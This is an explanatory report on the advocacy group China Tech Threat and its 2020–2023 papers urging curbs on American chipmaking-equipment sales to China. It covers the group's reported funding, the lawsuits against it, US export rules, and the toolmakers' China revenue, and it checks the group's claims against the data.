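# China Tech Threat's reports on sales of American chipmaking equipment to China

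## Who is China Tech Threat, and what do its equipment reports cover?

China Tech Threat is an advocacy group that campaigns in the United States against technology from companies with ties to the Chinese state. Between October 2020 and August 2023 it published five papers on semiconductors. It argued that American companies were helping China build a chip industry that supplied the Chinese armed forces and would in time drive American producers out of business. It directed much of this criticism at Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which make the machines that chip factories use. Their trade with China was largely legal, since US export rules required a licence only for some machines and some customers. The group wanted the government to stop far more of this trade.

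### The people

John Strand, a Danish telecoms consultant, and his American-born wife, Roslyn Layton, founded China Tech Threat in 2019, according to *Are America's Tech Companies Fanning the Flames of Anti-China Sentiment?*, an article in the Washington news outlet NOTUS. Strand's Copenhagen firm, Strand Consult, announced that it had launched the group's website.

Layton became the group's public face and main author. The author's note in Ferry and Layton (2023), *Cash Over Country*, lists her as executive vice president of Strand Consult, a visiting researcher at Aalborg University in Denmark and a fellow of the National Security Institute at George Mason University in Virginia. According to the institute's profile, *Roslyn Layton*, she has also served on a presidential transition team for the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator. Her doctorate was on internet regulation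 in 53 countries rather than chipmaking or export controls.

She was a Forbes contributor for years, and signed Layton (2020), *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security*, in that role. Forbes later told NOTUS that it had retracted more than 300 of her pieces for breaching its editorial guidelines, but declined to say which ones. Strand said the couple never learned the reason, and denied that she had any conflict of interest.

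Layton's co-author on several of the chip papers was Jeff Ferry, chief economist of the Coalition for a Prosperous America, which represents domestic manufacturers, labour unions and family farms. Ferry had earlier worked in marketing at Infinera, an American maker of optical networking equipment. The partnership added a protectionist argument about American factories to Layton's military one. The coalition's economists had won a professional prize in 2019 for a paper on the effects of a permanent tariff on Chinese imports. The coalition announced the last joint paper in *New CPA/CTT Cash Over Country Report Exposes American Companies Profiting From Deals*, where Ferry said that "neither free trade nor fair trade is possible with China".

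### Who pays for it

The group does not name its backers. Layton said this is because the Chinese government goes after people and companies that disagree with it. The fullest account of the backers is a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, Ford (2024), *Dell, Micron Backed a Group Raising Alarms on Rivals’ China Ties*. People with knowledge of the matter, speaking anonymously, told Ford that the computer maker Dell had been one of the group's main funders and that the memory-chip maker Micron had also given money. Ford could not establish how much either company gave, or whether others contributed. Dell did not respond to the article, and Micron declined to comment.

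Ford also reported, from the same kind of source and from documents, that China Tech Threat was a project of DCI Group, a Washington public affairs firm. DCI has a history of astroturfing (passing off corporate messages as independent or grassroots advocacy), and its clients have included Dell and Micron. NOTUS found the names of at least five DCI employees in the metadata of documents on China Tech Threat's website. Strand told NOTUS that Dell and Micron were not paying clients of his firm, and would not say whether DCI had paid him or Layton. His denial and Ford's report can both be true if the money went through DCI, but nobody has published a document showing that it did.

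Both reported funders compete with companies that the group attacks. Dell competes with Lenovo, the Chinese-founded computer maker, which got more of the group's attention than chips did. Ford counted nearly 900 mentions of Lenovo on the group's website, more than of Huawei and TikTok combined. Micron competes with Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes flash memory, and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes the working memory known as DRAM. Export controls that kept chipmaking machines from those two would help Micron directly. Micron would have much less reason to want controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker and another regular target, because SMIC does not compete with it in memory. Neither Ford nor NOTUS reported any money from the companies that make chipmaking machines, which this report calls toolmakers.

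In June 2024, YMTC sued Strand Consult and Layton in California, later adding DCI. Strand Consult and Layton did not dispute that they operated the site and wrote for it. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case, *Yangtze Memory Technologies, Inc. v. Strand Consult* (2025), because YMTC had not shown that the court had jurisdiction over any of the defendants. The judge left YMTC free to try again against Strand Consult and Layton.

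The next month YMTC sued Micron and DCI in Washington, and lost there too. In *Yangtze Memory Technologies, Inc. v. Micron Technology, Inc.*, Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on 13 August 2026 that the two publications at issue were political speech, and so not covered by the federal law on false advertising. Because a judge at that stage has to take the complaint's factual allegations as true, Nichols made no finding on whether Micron had paid for the campaign or whether the group's statements about YMTC were accurate.

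The legal scholar Tushnet (2026), in *anti-Chinese memory chips blog & report weren't commercial speech*, disagreed with the ruling. She argued that if the funding allegations are true, a paper urging Apple to leave YMTC for "existing suppliers like Micron" does look like commercial speech. That phrase comes from YMTC's complaint, which cut the sentence short. The full sentence, which the ruling quotes, also names Kioxia, Samsung, SK Hynix, Western Digital and Intel.

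### What the machines do

A fab, or chip factory, builds chips in layers on thin discs of silicon. Each layer goes through roughly the same cycle. A deposition machine covers the disc with a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor. A second machine spreads a light-sensitive coating over the film, and a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the coating. Part of the coating is then washed away, and an etching machine removes the exposed film, usually with an electrically charged gas. Inspection machines look for defects and check whether the new features are the right size and line up with the layer below. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times to make a working chip.

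Different companies lead at different steps. Applied Materials has the widest range of products and leads in deposition. Lam Research leads in etching and is also strong in deposition. KLA dominates inspection and measurement. ASML of the Netherlands dominates lithography and is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips. Tokyo Electron of Japan leads in the machines that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating, and competes with Lam and Applied in etching and deposition. The House Select Committee on the CCP investigated these five companies in *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025).

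A rule about Chinese memory fabs affects Lam more than most equipment makers because Lam specializes in the deposition and etching needed to make flash memory. Flash makers such as YMTC stack their memory cells in a hundred or more layers, which Layton compares to putting books on a shelf instead of laying them out on a table. To build the stack, a fab deposits layers of film and then etches deep, narrow holes through all of them.

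A fab cannot skip a step, because without etching the lithography pattern never gets into the film, and without inspection engineers cannot find out why their chips fail. Fabs also rely on toolmakers for spare parts, software and visiting engineers long after the sale. China has its own toolmakers, but CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found serious weaknesses in almost every part of their industry, the worst of them in lithography, measurement and inspection. Layton put the combined share of the United States, the Netherlands and Japan in advanced chipmaking equipment at 90 percent. That concentration makes export controls effective, but an American ban can shift sales to ASML or Tokyo Electron, where their products overlap with American ones, unless the Dutch and Japanese governments also restrict sales.

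### Legacy and advanced chips

The industry names each generation of chipmaking process by a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. The number once described a physical part of the transistor but is now mostly a label. Legacy chips are made with older processes, usually 28 nanometres and above, though Ferry and Layton note that some definitions reach down to 14. In the Washington Examiner's *US fears China could make West dependent on ‘legacy’ chips* (2024), Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said legacy chips go into cars, household appliances, medical devices and "every pacemaker". Most military equipment uses them too. Ferry and Layton cite Iron Dome, the Israeli missile defence system, which in 2012 ran entirely on chips that would now count as legacy.

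China is a large and fast-growing producer of such chips. In *Running on Ice*, Rhodium Group expected that within three to five years China would add nearly as much capacity at 50 to 180 nanometres as the rest of the world combined would add.

Older machines can often do newer work, with more steps and more waste, so legacy and advanced production are not sharply divided. Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip in August 2023, and an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) pointed out that older lithography machines can make such chips at a higher cost.

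### How the export rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules and grants licences. Some of its controls apply to the product, so certain machines need a licence for China whoever the buyer is. Other controls depend on the buyer, and companies need a licence to send specified US goods to foreign organisations on the Entity List. A narrower designation, military end user, requires a licence for certain goods when the buyer has ties to a foreign military. BIS gave SMIC this designation in September 2020 and moved the company to the Entity List before the end of the year.

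Putting a company on the Entity List restricts exports to it without banning them completely, and the effect depends on how BIS treats licence applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. For SMIC, BIS applied that presumption only to items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and judged applications for everything else case by case.

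The group soon used the results as one of its main pieces of evidence. Ferry and Layton wrote that between November 2020 and April 2021 the Commerce Department "either approved or returned without action" 99.5 percent of applications to supply SMIC. But an exporter whose application is returned without action has not received a licence. The approval rate was lower, though still very high, at 91.3 percent, according to House committee figures cited in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Letting China Dominate Legacy Chip Production Would Be a Catastrophic Mistake*. Layton is a fellow of that foundation. The approved licences were worth $41.89 billion, but a licence only limits how much a company may ship, and actual sales can be far lower.

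On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration added controls that depend on what a fab produces. Exporters needed a licence to send equipment to any fab in China that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to help such a fab. BIS would deny applications for Chinese-owned fabs by default. The same package restricted sales of the most powerful computing chips. A fab that made only legacy chips could still buy most American machines.

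Three weeks later, BIS published guidance on Chinese sites that make both kinds of chip. Where a company had several buildings on one campus, the exporter had to take sufficient care to ensure that its machine would be used only for unrestricted production. Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, later said the company could ship some products it had initially held back. Ferry and Layton doubted that anyone could enforce the distinction. They said the US government had two officers to check how all controlled American technology was used in China.

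### The papers

The five papers, in order, are:

- *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security* (October 2020): Layton reviewed ten policy papers on equipment exports and asked BIS to put SMIC, YMTC and CXMT on the Entity List.
- *Maintaining U.S. Leadership in Semiconductors and Countering China's Threats* (March 2021): Layton and Ferry, in their first joint paper, turned to America's position in the chip industry and the Chinese challenge to it.
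- *Silicon Sellout* (June 2022): Layton and Ferry urged Apple to give up its plan to buy YMTC memory, and asked Washington to restrict technology exports to the company and imports from it.
- *Every Chip Matters* (April 2023): the group warned of a coming Chinese monopoly in legacy chips.
- *Cash Over Country* (August 2023): Ferry and Layton drew on company accounts to argue that the three American toolmakers were profiting from China's legacy chip industry, and called for an end to those sales.

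The first and last papers deal most directly with equipment, and between them the group came to target more of China's chip industry. In 2020 Layton concentrated on chipmakers with reported military ties and preferred what she called a "Balanced Approach" over fully separating the two countries' technology industries. By January 2021, a post on the group's website was calling for the United States to "decouple" its entire semiconductor industry from China. The October 2022 controls covered advanced fabs, which left legacy production as the largest part of the trade still open in 2023, and the group's last two chip papers were about legacy production.

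*Cash Over Country* appears to be the last of the equipment papers. Layton's list of her work, *Research on Chinese Government Technologies*, runs to March 2024 and includes no later equipment paper. Its most recent item for the group is a January 2024 filing with the Federal Communications Commission. It is unclear whether China Tech Threat is still active in December 2026. The 2026 ruling in Washington concerned only publications from 2021 and 2022.

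## Why did the group oppose sales to SMIC, YMTC and other Chinese chipmakers?

China Tech Threat gave two main reasons. From 2020 to 2022 it argued that SMIC, YMTC and CXMT had ties to the Chinese armed forces. In 2023 it added that Chinese companies would use state subsidies to take over the market for legacy chips. The second reason applied to every Chinese chipmaker, whoever its customers were.

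### The evidence of military ties

The military argument starts with military-civil fusion, the Chinese state policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian industry and the armed forces. Layton argued in 2020 that this policy leaves no clear line between the two, so American sellers cannot reliably keep their technology out of Chinese weapons. That reasoning would make any Chinese customer suspect, but she asked BIS to list particular companies with "demonstrated ties" to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which required evidence about each one.

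Her best evidence was about SMIC and came from James Mulvenon, who has written three books on the Chinese military, intelligence and commerce, and his colleagues at the American firm SOS International. They found that PLA researchers were using SMIC's chips and manufacturing processes. Some research on radiation hardening, which protects chips in space and military equipment, relied on a SMIC process design kit, the files and rules engineers need to design a chip for a particular factory. CIRA, the research group that released the study, also describes an ongoing relationship between SMIC and CETC, a state-owned developer of military electronics.

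Layton took this to mean that SMIC's technology was "tailored for their purposes", which goes further than the evidence. Chipmakers give customers design kits for standard processes, so a military researcher's use of one does not prove that anything was made specially. A research project also does not show that SMIC makes chips for weapons in service. SMIC called the claims of military ties "untrue statements and false accusations", but the US government cited evidence of its dealings with China's military industry when it put the company on the Entity List. The Defense Department also added SMIC to its own list of Chinese military companies, as the market research firm TrendForce reported.

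In 2020, Layton argued against sales to YMTC by pointing to its owner, Tsinghua Unigroup, which she said also controlled Tsinghua University, home to nine defence laboratories. She had the relationship between Unigroup and the university backwards. *Silicon Sellout* (Layton and Ferry, 2022) correctly described Unigroup as an investment fund controlled by the university. Either way, defence laboratories at the university are weak evidence about what YMTC makes or for whom. Layton also noted that Huawei was among YMTC's first customers, but Huawei sells phones and telecoms equipment, so its purchases don't show that YMTC supplied the army.

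A second, more direct Mulvenon report, from December 2020, identified YMTC executives and board members who were leading efforts to modernize the Chinese military, according to Layton and Ferry. That finding does not identify any military equipment that contains YMTC memory.

The case against CXMT was the weakest. Layton wrote that YMTC and CXMT "operate with the PLA", but she named no military customer, contract or research project for CXMT. She pointed instead to its support from government programmes, its role as a "pilot demonstration" of the Made in China 2025 industrial plan, and managers who also held Communist Party posts. She added that it might be infringing patents. The group itself later said that nearly all Chinese-owned chipmakers have large state shareholdings and party officials on their boards, so such ties do not distinguish a military supplier from other Chinese chipmakers.

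### YMTC and the iPhone

*Silicon Sellout* followed reports that Apple was testing YMTC's flash memory for the iPhone 14. Layton and Ferry warned that the chips could carry hidden features for spying on users or shutting phones down. Their main precedent was an allegation that the Chinese military had secretly added tiny chips to circuit boards made for Supermicro, a computer maker. They also cited a thriller in which Chinese chips keep American fighter jets from flying. They gave no example of a tampered YMTC chip.

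The commercial part of their argument was better supported. YMTC had received an estimated $24 billion in subsidies, and the analyst firm Yole expected its share of flash memory production to reach 13 percent by 2027. Yole also forecast that prices could fall by about half, partly because of YMTC's aggressive pricing. Layton and Ferry concluded that at least one rival would probably leave the market and that the United States could become dependent on Chinese flash memory. A 13 percent share would make YMTC a serious competitor but would leave the United States far from dependent on it.

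The group also had new evidence on Huawei. After a report by the firm TechInsights, the Commerce Department was investigating whether YMTC had broken US export rules by supplying memory for a Huawei phone. The surveillance-camera maker Hikvision, which was on the Entity List, advertised that its products contained YMTC storage. Both cases bear on whether YMTC respected US restrictions on its customers, but they are not evidence of military use.

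The Internet Governance Project considered the security case against YMTC protectionist. It pointed out that the complaints were always about consumer electronics rather than chips for defence or aerospace, and thought fear for the American memory industry was the likelier motive. The reported funding from Micron is consistent with that view, but a commercial motive would not make Mulvenon's findings about YMTC's managers wrong.

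Apple froze its plan to buy memory chips from YMTC in October 2022, after the United States tightened export controls, according to MacRumors' *Apple Freezes Plan to Buy Memory Chips From China's YMTC* (2022). Apple had planned to use the chips first in iPhones sold in China, and might eventually have bought up to 40 percent of the flash memory for all iPhones from YMTC. Apple's memory supply became a political issue again in July 2026, when senators objected to its plans during a memory shortage, according to a news report posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).

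### When the government restricted the three companies

BIS designated SMIC a military end user on 25 September 2020 and announced its addition to the Entity List on 18 December. The group's second paper, *Maintaining U.S. Leadership in Semiconductors and Countering China's Threats* (Ferry and Layton, 2021), confuses the two steps. It says SMIC became a military end user in December, but its endnote cites a newspaper story about the Entity List. Layton's 2020 paper gives the correct September date for the designation, and *Cash Over Country* correctly dates the Entity listing to 2020.

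BIS added YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022, on harsher terms than it had applied to SMIC. According to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, YMTC faced a presumption of denial for everything covered by US export rules, while SMIC faced it only for items uniquely needed for advanced chips. There is no sign that BIS has since removed either company from the list.

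There is also no clear evidence that BIS has ever put CXMT on the list. CXMT was unrestricted in March 2021, and in 2022 BIS was reportedly considering limits on the company's equipment purchases. The October 2022 controls would still cover part of its business, because they apply to DRAM chips of 18 nanometres or less. In 2020 CXMT was making 19-nanometre chips and preparing 17-nanometre ones.

### The legacy-chip argument

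*Every Chip Matters* turned from the military argument to an economic one. In its post on the paper, the Foundation for American Innovation said it expected subsidized Chinese companies to undercut their competitors, take their customers and drive them out of business. The post gave solar panels and Huawei's telecoms equipment as precedents. In *Cash Over Country*, Ferry and Layton added that profits from simpler chips pay for the research and factories needed to make advanced ones. If they are right, selling machines for legacy production helps finance the advanced production that Washington is trying to prevent.

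They also warned that dependence on Chinese chips would let China deliberately cause a shortage like the one during the pandemic, which Ford said had reduced its production by 1.3 million vehicles. Ferry and Layton quoted a Peking University professor who said that a large share of the legacy market would give China a "bargaining position" against American controls on advanced chips. They also worried about chip supplies for the American armed forces.

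Their forecast of Chinese growth is less reliable. They wrote in 2023 that China's share of world chip manufacturing would rise from about 15 percent in 2020 to 40 percent by 2030. Both of their earlier joint papers put the 2030 share at 24 percent, and they did not explain the change. All these shares include chips made in foreign-owned fabs in China.

Other analysts supported the first part of the argument. Chris Miller, who writes on the history of the chip industry, told the House Select Committee on the CCP that Chinese firms were "highly likely to win market share" in the more standardized legacy chips, though he thought Western firms might keep a technical lead in some segments for years. Fortune (2024) quoted an analyst who said that Chinese producers could already compete on price but trailed the best legacy chipmakers in technology. BIS later warned that Chinese dominance in legacy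 chips could threaten supplies for telecoms, cars, defence and medicine.

The claim that a larger share of the legacy chip market would help Chinese firms develop advanced chips is harder to establish. Ferry and Layton expected these firms to sell cheaply and build too many factories, which would lower prices for all chipmakers, including the Chinese ones. Legacy chip sales could fund advanced research only if enough rivals closed for prices to recover. Until then, the Chinese state would be funding both legacy production and advanced research.

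The group needed evidence about a specific company to call it a military supplier. Under the new market argument, even a Chinese fab that makes chips only for washing machines is a threat, because it takes business from fabs elsewhere. *Cash Over Country* therefore asked Washington to stop American toolmakers selling to any Chinese chip manufacturer. The argument had a partial precedent in 2018, when BIS put the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List partly because its planned output threatened the American firms that supplied memory for military systems.

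### What the SMIC licence figures mean

The group's figure for SMIC licences comes from data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in October 2021. The law firm summary Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* gives the full counts for 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021:

| Outcome | Applications | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 188 | 91.3% | $41.89 billion |
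| Returned without action | 17 | 8.3% | $1.16 billion |
| Denied | 1 | 0.5% | $57 million |
| Total | 206 | | $43.11 billion |

*Cash Over Country* got its 99.5 percent figure by adding the returned applications to the approved ones, for a total of 205 out of 206. Without the returned applications, BIS approved 188 of the 189 it decided, which is also 99.5 percent.

Returned applications are not clearly approvals or denials. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Licensing Data Report Breakdown for PRC Companies on the Entity List* (2023), an application can be returned because the paperwork is incomplete, the applicant has withdrawn, or the exporter does not need a licence and may be free to ship. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* shows that approval rates depend on how these cases are counted. Unlike the group, BIS (2024) counted returned applications with denials and revocations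 when it reported blocking more than $337 billion of the nearly $560 billion in applications involving listed Chinese companies in 2021.

BIS's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) explains why the value of licences can far exceed actual sales. A licence generally lasts four years, and its value is the exporter's estimate of what it may ship in that time. Many licences are never fully used. A licence can also involve a listed company that is only an intermediary and receives none of the goods. For comparison, the three American toolmakers sold about $15.3 billion of equipment to all of China in 2022. Even the House Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman did not clearly distinguish licence value from sales when he wrote, in *McCaul Demands Commerce's BIS Verify SMIC Is Not Violating U.S. Export Controls*, that BIS had approved $40 billion "worth of exports"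 to SMIC.

The approval rate is also limited as evidence, partly because exporters tend to apply when they expect to succeed. BIS objected that the data were "an arbitrary snapshot in time", according to the law firm Barnes Richardson's note *BIS Has Approved $100 Billion Worth of Huawei and SMIC Export Licenses* (2021). Industry sources told CSIS that after August 2021 BIS typically denied nearly all applications to supply SMIC's most advanced fabs.

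The wording of the SMIC rule is stronger evidence of failure, because almost no machine is uniquely needed for chips at 10 nanometres or below. CSIS's sources said that fabs could sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of their 14-nanometre equipment for the next generation. An exporter could truthfully say that its machine had other uses, and officials would often approve the sale. Some equipment that American companies made in Singapore or Malaysia did not need a licence. Much of the problem was that the rule was badly written, though Ferry and Layton accused the Commerce Department of rubber-stamping applications.

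### Could legacy machines end up making advanced chips?

BIS's October 2022 guidance on mixed sites let toolmakers supply a building that made legacy chips even if the building next door made advanced ones. Ferry and Layton asked whether the sellers' checks went beyond accepting the customer's promise.

The rules required more than a promise. According to CSIS, they in practice banned all shipments to SMIC's two advanced fabs in Shanghai, SN1 and SN2. For SMIC's other sites, sellers were to get a signed statement of the machine's intended use and weigh it against any other available information. If a seller knew that a site made chips but could not tell which kind, it usually could not ship. But these checks came before the sale, and a fab could change its plans afterwards. In 2021, a Chinese news outlet reported that SMIC planned to open one Shanghai factory at 28 nanometres and later upgrade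 it to 14.

Huawei's August 2023 phone was the first big test of the group's claim that American equipment was helping Chinese companies move up to advanced chips. *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* (Koc and Hawkins, 2024) supports the claim. It cites people with knowledge of the matter who said that SMIC had made the phone's 7-nanometre chip with machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research. Some of the same people said that SMIC had obtained the machines before the October 2022 ban, so their account is not evidence that SMIC got round the mixed-site guidance. CSIS found that SMIC was selling simpler 7-nanometre chips by July 2022 at the latest.

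Evidence of diversion after the ban is disputed. CSIS quoted analysts at the consultancy SemiAnalysis who said that SMIC was buying tools for 28-nanometre production and using them to make 7-nanometre chips. One industry source called the diversion of materials and spare parts "rampant", while others said the rumours about complete machines were entirely false. Nobody offered proof, and CSIS called for an investigation.

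The controls did hold SMIC back in other ways. CSIS's sources put SMIC's yield, the share of usable chips on each silicon wafer, at roughly 50 percent in 2023, compared with 76 percent for Taiwan's TSMC at a similar stage in 2017. By late 2024 the controls had stalled Huawei's progress on new chips, according to Fortune's *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI product* (2024).

More recent findings support the concern about older machines. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) estimated in *The Lithography Loophole* that Chinese companies bought about 90 of ASML's immersion lithography machines in 2024. These machines use older technology than the extreme-ultraviolet ones that China cannot buy, but a fab can use them to make 7-nanometre chips by exposing the most demanding layers two, three or four times. SMIC is developing a 5-nanometre process in the same way, which costs an estimated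 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent.

Fedasiuk and Torres nevertheless expected that China could meet Huawei's target of 1.6 million AI processor chips in 2026 with its existing machines. ASML, a Dutch company, had shipped the machines legally, so neither better checks on diversion nor a ban on American toolmakers alone would have stopped the sales.

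## How much did the toolmakers earn in China, and how do the American firms compare with ASML and Tokyo Electron?

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together sold $15.3 billion of equipment and services in China in their 2022 fiscal years, about twice as much as in 2018. *Cash Over Country* presented the increase as evidence that the companies were putting profit before national security, but most of it matched the growth in their industry's worldwide sales. China's share of sales rose much faster in 2023 and 2024, when ASML added more Chinese revenue than the three American companies combined.

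### The three American companies

Ferry and Layton took these figures from the companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | China, 2018 | China, 2022 | Change | US, 2018 | US, 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | 5,113 | 7,254 | +42% | 1,532 | 3,104 | +103% |
| Lam Research | 1,784 | 5,412 | +203% | 820 | 1,147 | +40% |
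| KLA | 643 | 2,660 | +314% | 494 | 928 | +88% |
| Total | 7,540 | 15,325 | +103% | 2,846 | 5,179 | +82% |

Lam accounted for nearly half of the increase in China. Ferry and Layton attribute this to Lam's strength in memory chips, which they thought China wanted to master before other kinds. Applied, the largest of the three, fits their argument less well. Its sales doubled in the United States and rose by 42 percent in China, although China still added more revenue ($2.1 billion, against $1.6 billion from the United States).

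These figures are for sales, not profits, and the paper exaggerates them in places. It says the toolmakers have "raked in hundreds of billions of dollars from China", but its own data add up to $67.7 billion over five years, including ASML's sales.

It also says that BIS's October 2022 guidance on mixed sites let each American company earn hundreds of millions of dollars more, but gives no source for the amounts. The nearest thing to support is a remark by KLA's finance chief, Bren Higgins, in January 2023. He expected an extra "couple of hundred million or so" in revenue and said the probable reason was new Chinese capacity for legacy chips.

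### Adding ASML

Ferry and Layton also combined the three companies' results with ASML's, again in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Total revenue | Sales to China | China's share | Sales to US | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 45,281 | 9,715 | 21.5% | 5,162 | 11.4% |
| 2019 | 43,306 | 9,152 | 21.1% | 5,434 | 12.5% |
| 2020 | 50,102 | 12,686 | 25.3% | 4,972 | 9.9% |
| 2021 | 66,569 | 17,738 | 26.6% | 5,345 | 8.0% |
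| 2022 | 74,456 | 18,388 | 24.7% | 7,270 | 9.8% |

The four companies' sales to China rose by 89 percent, which China Tech Threat called "astonishing", while their total revenue rose by 64 percent in the same period. If sales to China had also grown by 64 percent, they would have reached about $16.0 billion in 2022. China's larger share of the business therefore explains about $2.4 billion of the $8.7 billion increase in sales to China, or a little over a quarter.

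Almost all the growth came in 2020 and 2021. In 2022 sales to China rose by only 4 percent, while sales to the United States rose by 36 percent, and China's share fell. These figures weaken the claim that the toolmakers were turning away from America and towards China, but not the group's objection to what Chinese chipmakers might do with the machines.

Subtracting the American companies' sales from the combined figures shows that ASML's sales to China rose about 41 percent, from about $2.2 billion in 2018 to $3.1 billion in 2022. The American companies' sales to China grew more than twice as fast, which gave China Tech Threat some reason to concentrate on them. The comparison is a little unfair to the American companies, though, because ASML reports in euros. The euro was weaker in 2022 than in 2018, so ASML's sales grew faster in euros than in dollars.

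### What counts as a sale to China

Companies report revenue by where the customer uses the machine, regardless of who owns the factory. A machine for a Samsung or SK Hynix plant in China counts as a Chinese sale, just like one for SMIC. Ferry and Layton said elsewhere in the paper that foreign companies owned much of China's chip production, but they still used the full China figures to show what American companies earned from "Chinese government-aligned firms".

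Later data show roughly how much difference this makes. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in October 2025, used data obtained from all five big toolmakers. It found that 69 percent of their 2024 revenue from China came from companies majority-owned by the Chinese state, and that each toolmaker had more than doubled the share of its worldwide revenue from such companies since 2022. This implies that state-owned companies provided only about half of the China revenue in 2022, or less. The rest came from private Chinese companies and foreign ones.

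Another problem is that the companies' fiscal years end at different times. Lam's and KLA's end in June, Applied's in late October and ASML's in December. Lam's and KLA's 2022 figures therefore stop more than three months before the October 2022 export controls, and Applied's stop a few weeks after them, so the revenue table shows almost nothing about how the companies responded to those controls.

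### Tokyo Electron and the surge of 2023 and 2024

Ferry and Layton called their four companies the four largest toolmakers, although Tokyo Electron is bigger than KLA, one of the four. Their paper also cites a White House review that found Chinese chipmakers relied mainly on five toolmakers. China Tech Threat does not appear to have published a revenue comparison that includes Tokyo Electron. Ferry and Layton's 2021 paper mentioned Japanese suppliers only alongside American and European ones.

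The House committee's figures include Tokyo Electron, which Ferry and Layton left out. China spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in 2024, which was 39 percent of their revenue and 66 percent more than in 2022. That implies the five sold about $22.9 billion to China in 2022, or 25 percent of their revenue. Ferry and Layton's total for the other four was $18.4 billion, which leaves about $4.5 billion, or roughly a fifth, for Tokyo Electron. Their figure for China's share of revenue, 24.7 percent, was still almost the same as the share implied by the committee's figures. The committee got its data from the companies, so the close match is a good sign that the group's totals were accurate.

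From 2022 to 2024, the five companies' worldwide revenue grew by only about 6 percent. If their sales to China had grown at the same rate, they would have reached about $24.4 billion in 2024. Actual sales were $13.6 billion higher. China's larger share of revenue accounts for about nine tenths of the increase in sales to China over those two years, compared with just over a quarter of the earlier increase that Ferry and Layton measured.

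Some of the toolmakers told the committee that customers outside China had cut their spending in 2023, and that they had made up for it by shipping China backlogged orders from 2021 and 2022. The toolmakers' total revenue from outside China fell by more than a tenth, which is consistent with this explanation. If the explanation is right, part of the surge would be temporary.

Caixin Global's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Tougher Curbs on Chipmaking Gear Exports to China* (2025) reported the committee's figures for China's share of revenue at Tokyo Electron, ASML and Applied. Lam's share can be calculated from its sales to restricted companies, which made up 25 percent of its total revenue and 59 percent of its China revenue. The KLA figures come from subtracting the other four companies' figures from the total, and rounding makes them less certain. The dollar amounts are also estimates.

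| | China's share of revenue, fiscal 2024 | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron | 44% | about $5.8 billion |
| Lam Research | about 42% | about $6.3 billion |
| KLA | probably over 40% | $4–5 billion |
| Applied Materials | 36% | about $9.8 billion |
| ASML | 36% | about $11.5 billion |
| All five | 39% | $38 billion |

By 2024, the American companies were not unusually dependent on China. ASML had overtaken Applied as the largest seller there and accounted for more than half of the five companies' $15 billion increase since 2022. The three American companies together added about $5 billion.

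In 2024 China accounted for a larger share of ASML's unit sales than of its revenue, because ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, which are far more expensive, all went to other countries. China bought 70 percent of the immersion lithography machines that ASML sold that year, up from 26 percent in 2022, and 59 percent of its lithography machines of all kinds.

### Sales to restricted companies

The committee also looked at sales to "restricted" Chinese companies, which it defined as those on the Entity List, the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies or a Treasury list that limits American investment, along with their known affiliates. Such sales can be legal, and the committee did not accuse any toolmaker of a violation.

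Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to companies that were already restricted fell by 56 percent, to $786 million, and from 3.4 percent to 1.5 percent of their worldwide revenue. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to such companies more than tripled. In 2024 ASML sold them $2.98 billion of equipment and Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion, together about 9 percent of the two toolmakers' revenue. Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025) attributed the difference to inconsistencies between the American, Dutch and Japanese rules.

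One footnote in the committee's report differs from the main text on the American sales, apparently because it swaps two definitions. The main text is more likely to be right, since it gives both percentages and dollar amounts.

The contrast nearly disappears if the count includes companies that Washington restricted later. Customers that were on one of the lists by February 2025 provided 20 percent of Lam's and KLA's combined revenue in 2024, and 19 percent of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's. The committee left out Applied, which supplied data on a different basis. Washington added several large buyers to the Entity List only in December 2024, after most of the toolmakers' fiscal years had ended. They included SwaySure and Pengxinxu, two chipmakers that the committee linked to Huawei. Both were among the top 30 Chinese customers of each of the five toolmakers, as were SMIC and YMTC.

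This suggests that the American companies sold less to restricted customers because the law required it, and kept selling to similar customers that were not yet restricted. That supports Ferry and Layton's complaint that the rules covered too little of the trade, but not their decision to look mainly at American sellers.

Lam had the highest exposure of the three. Its sales to companies already restricted fell by around $900 million, from 7.5 percent of revenue in 2023 to about 3 percent in 2024. Over the same period, its sales to all companies restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. Because that larger group includes the companies already restricted, sales to its other members, which were not yet restricted, must have risen by nearly $3 billion.

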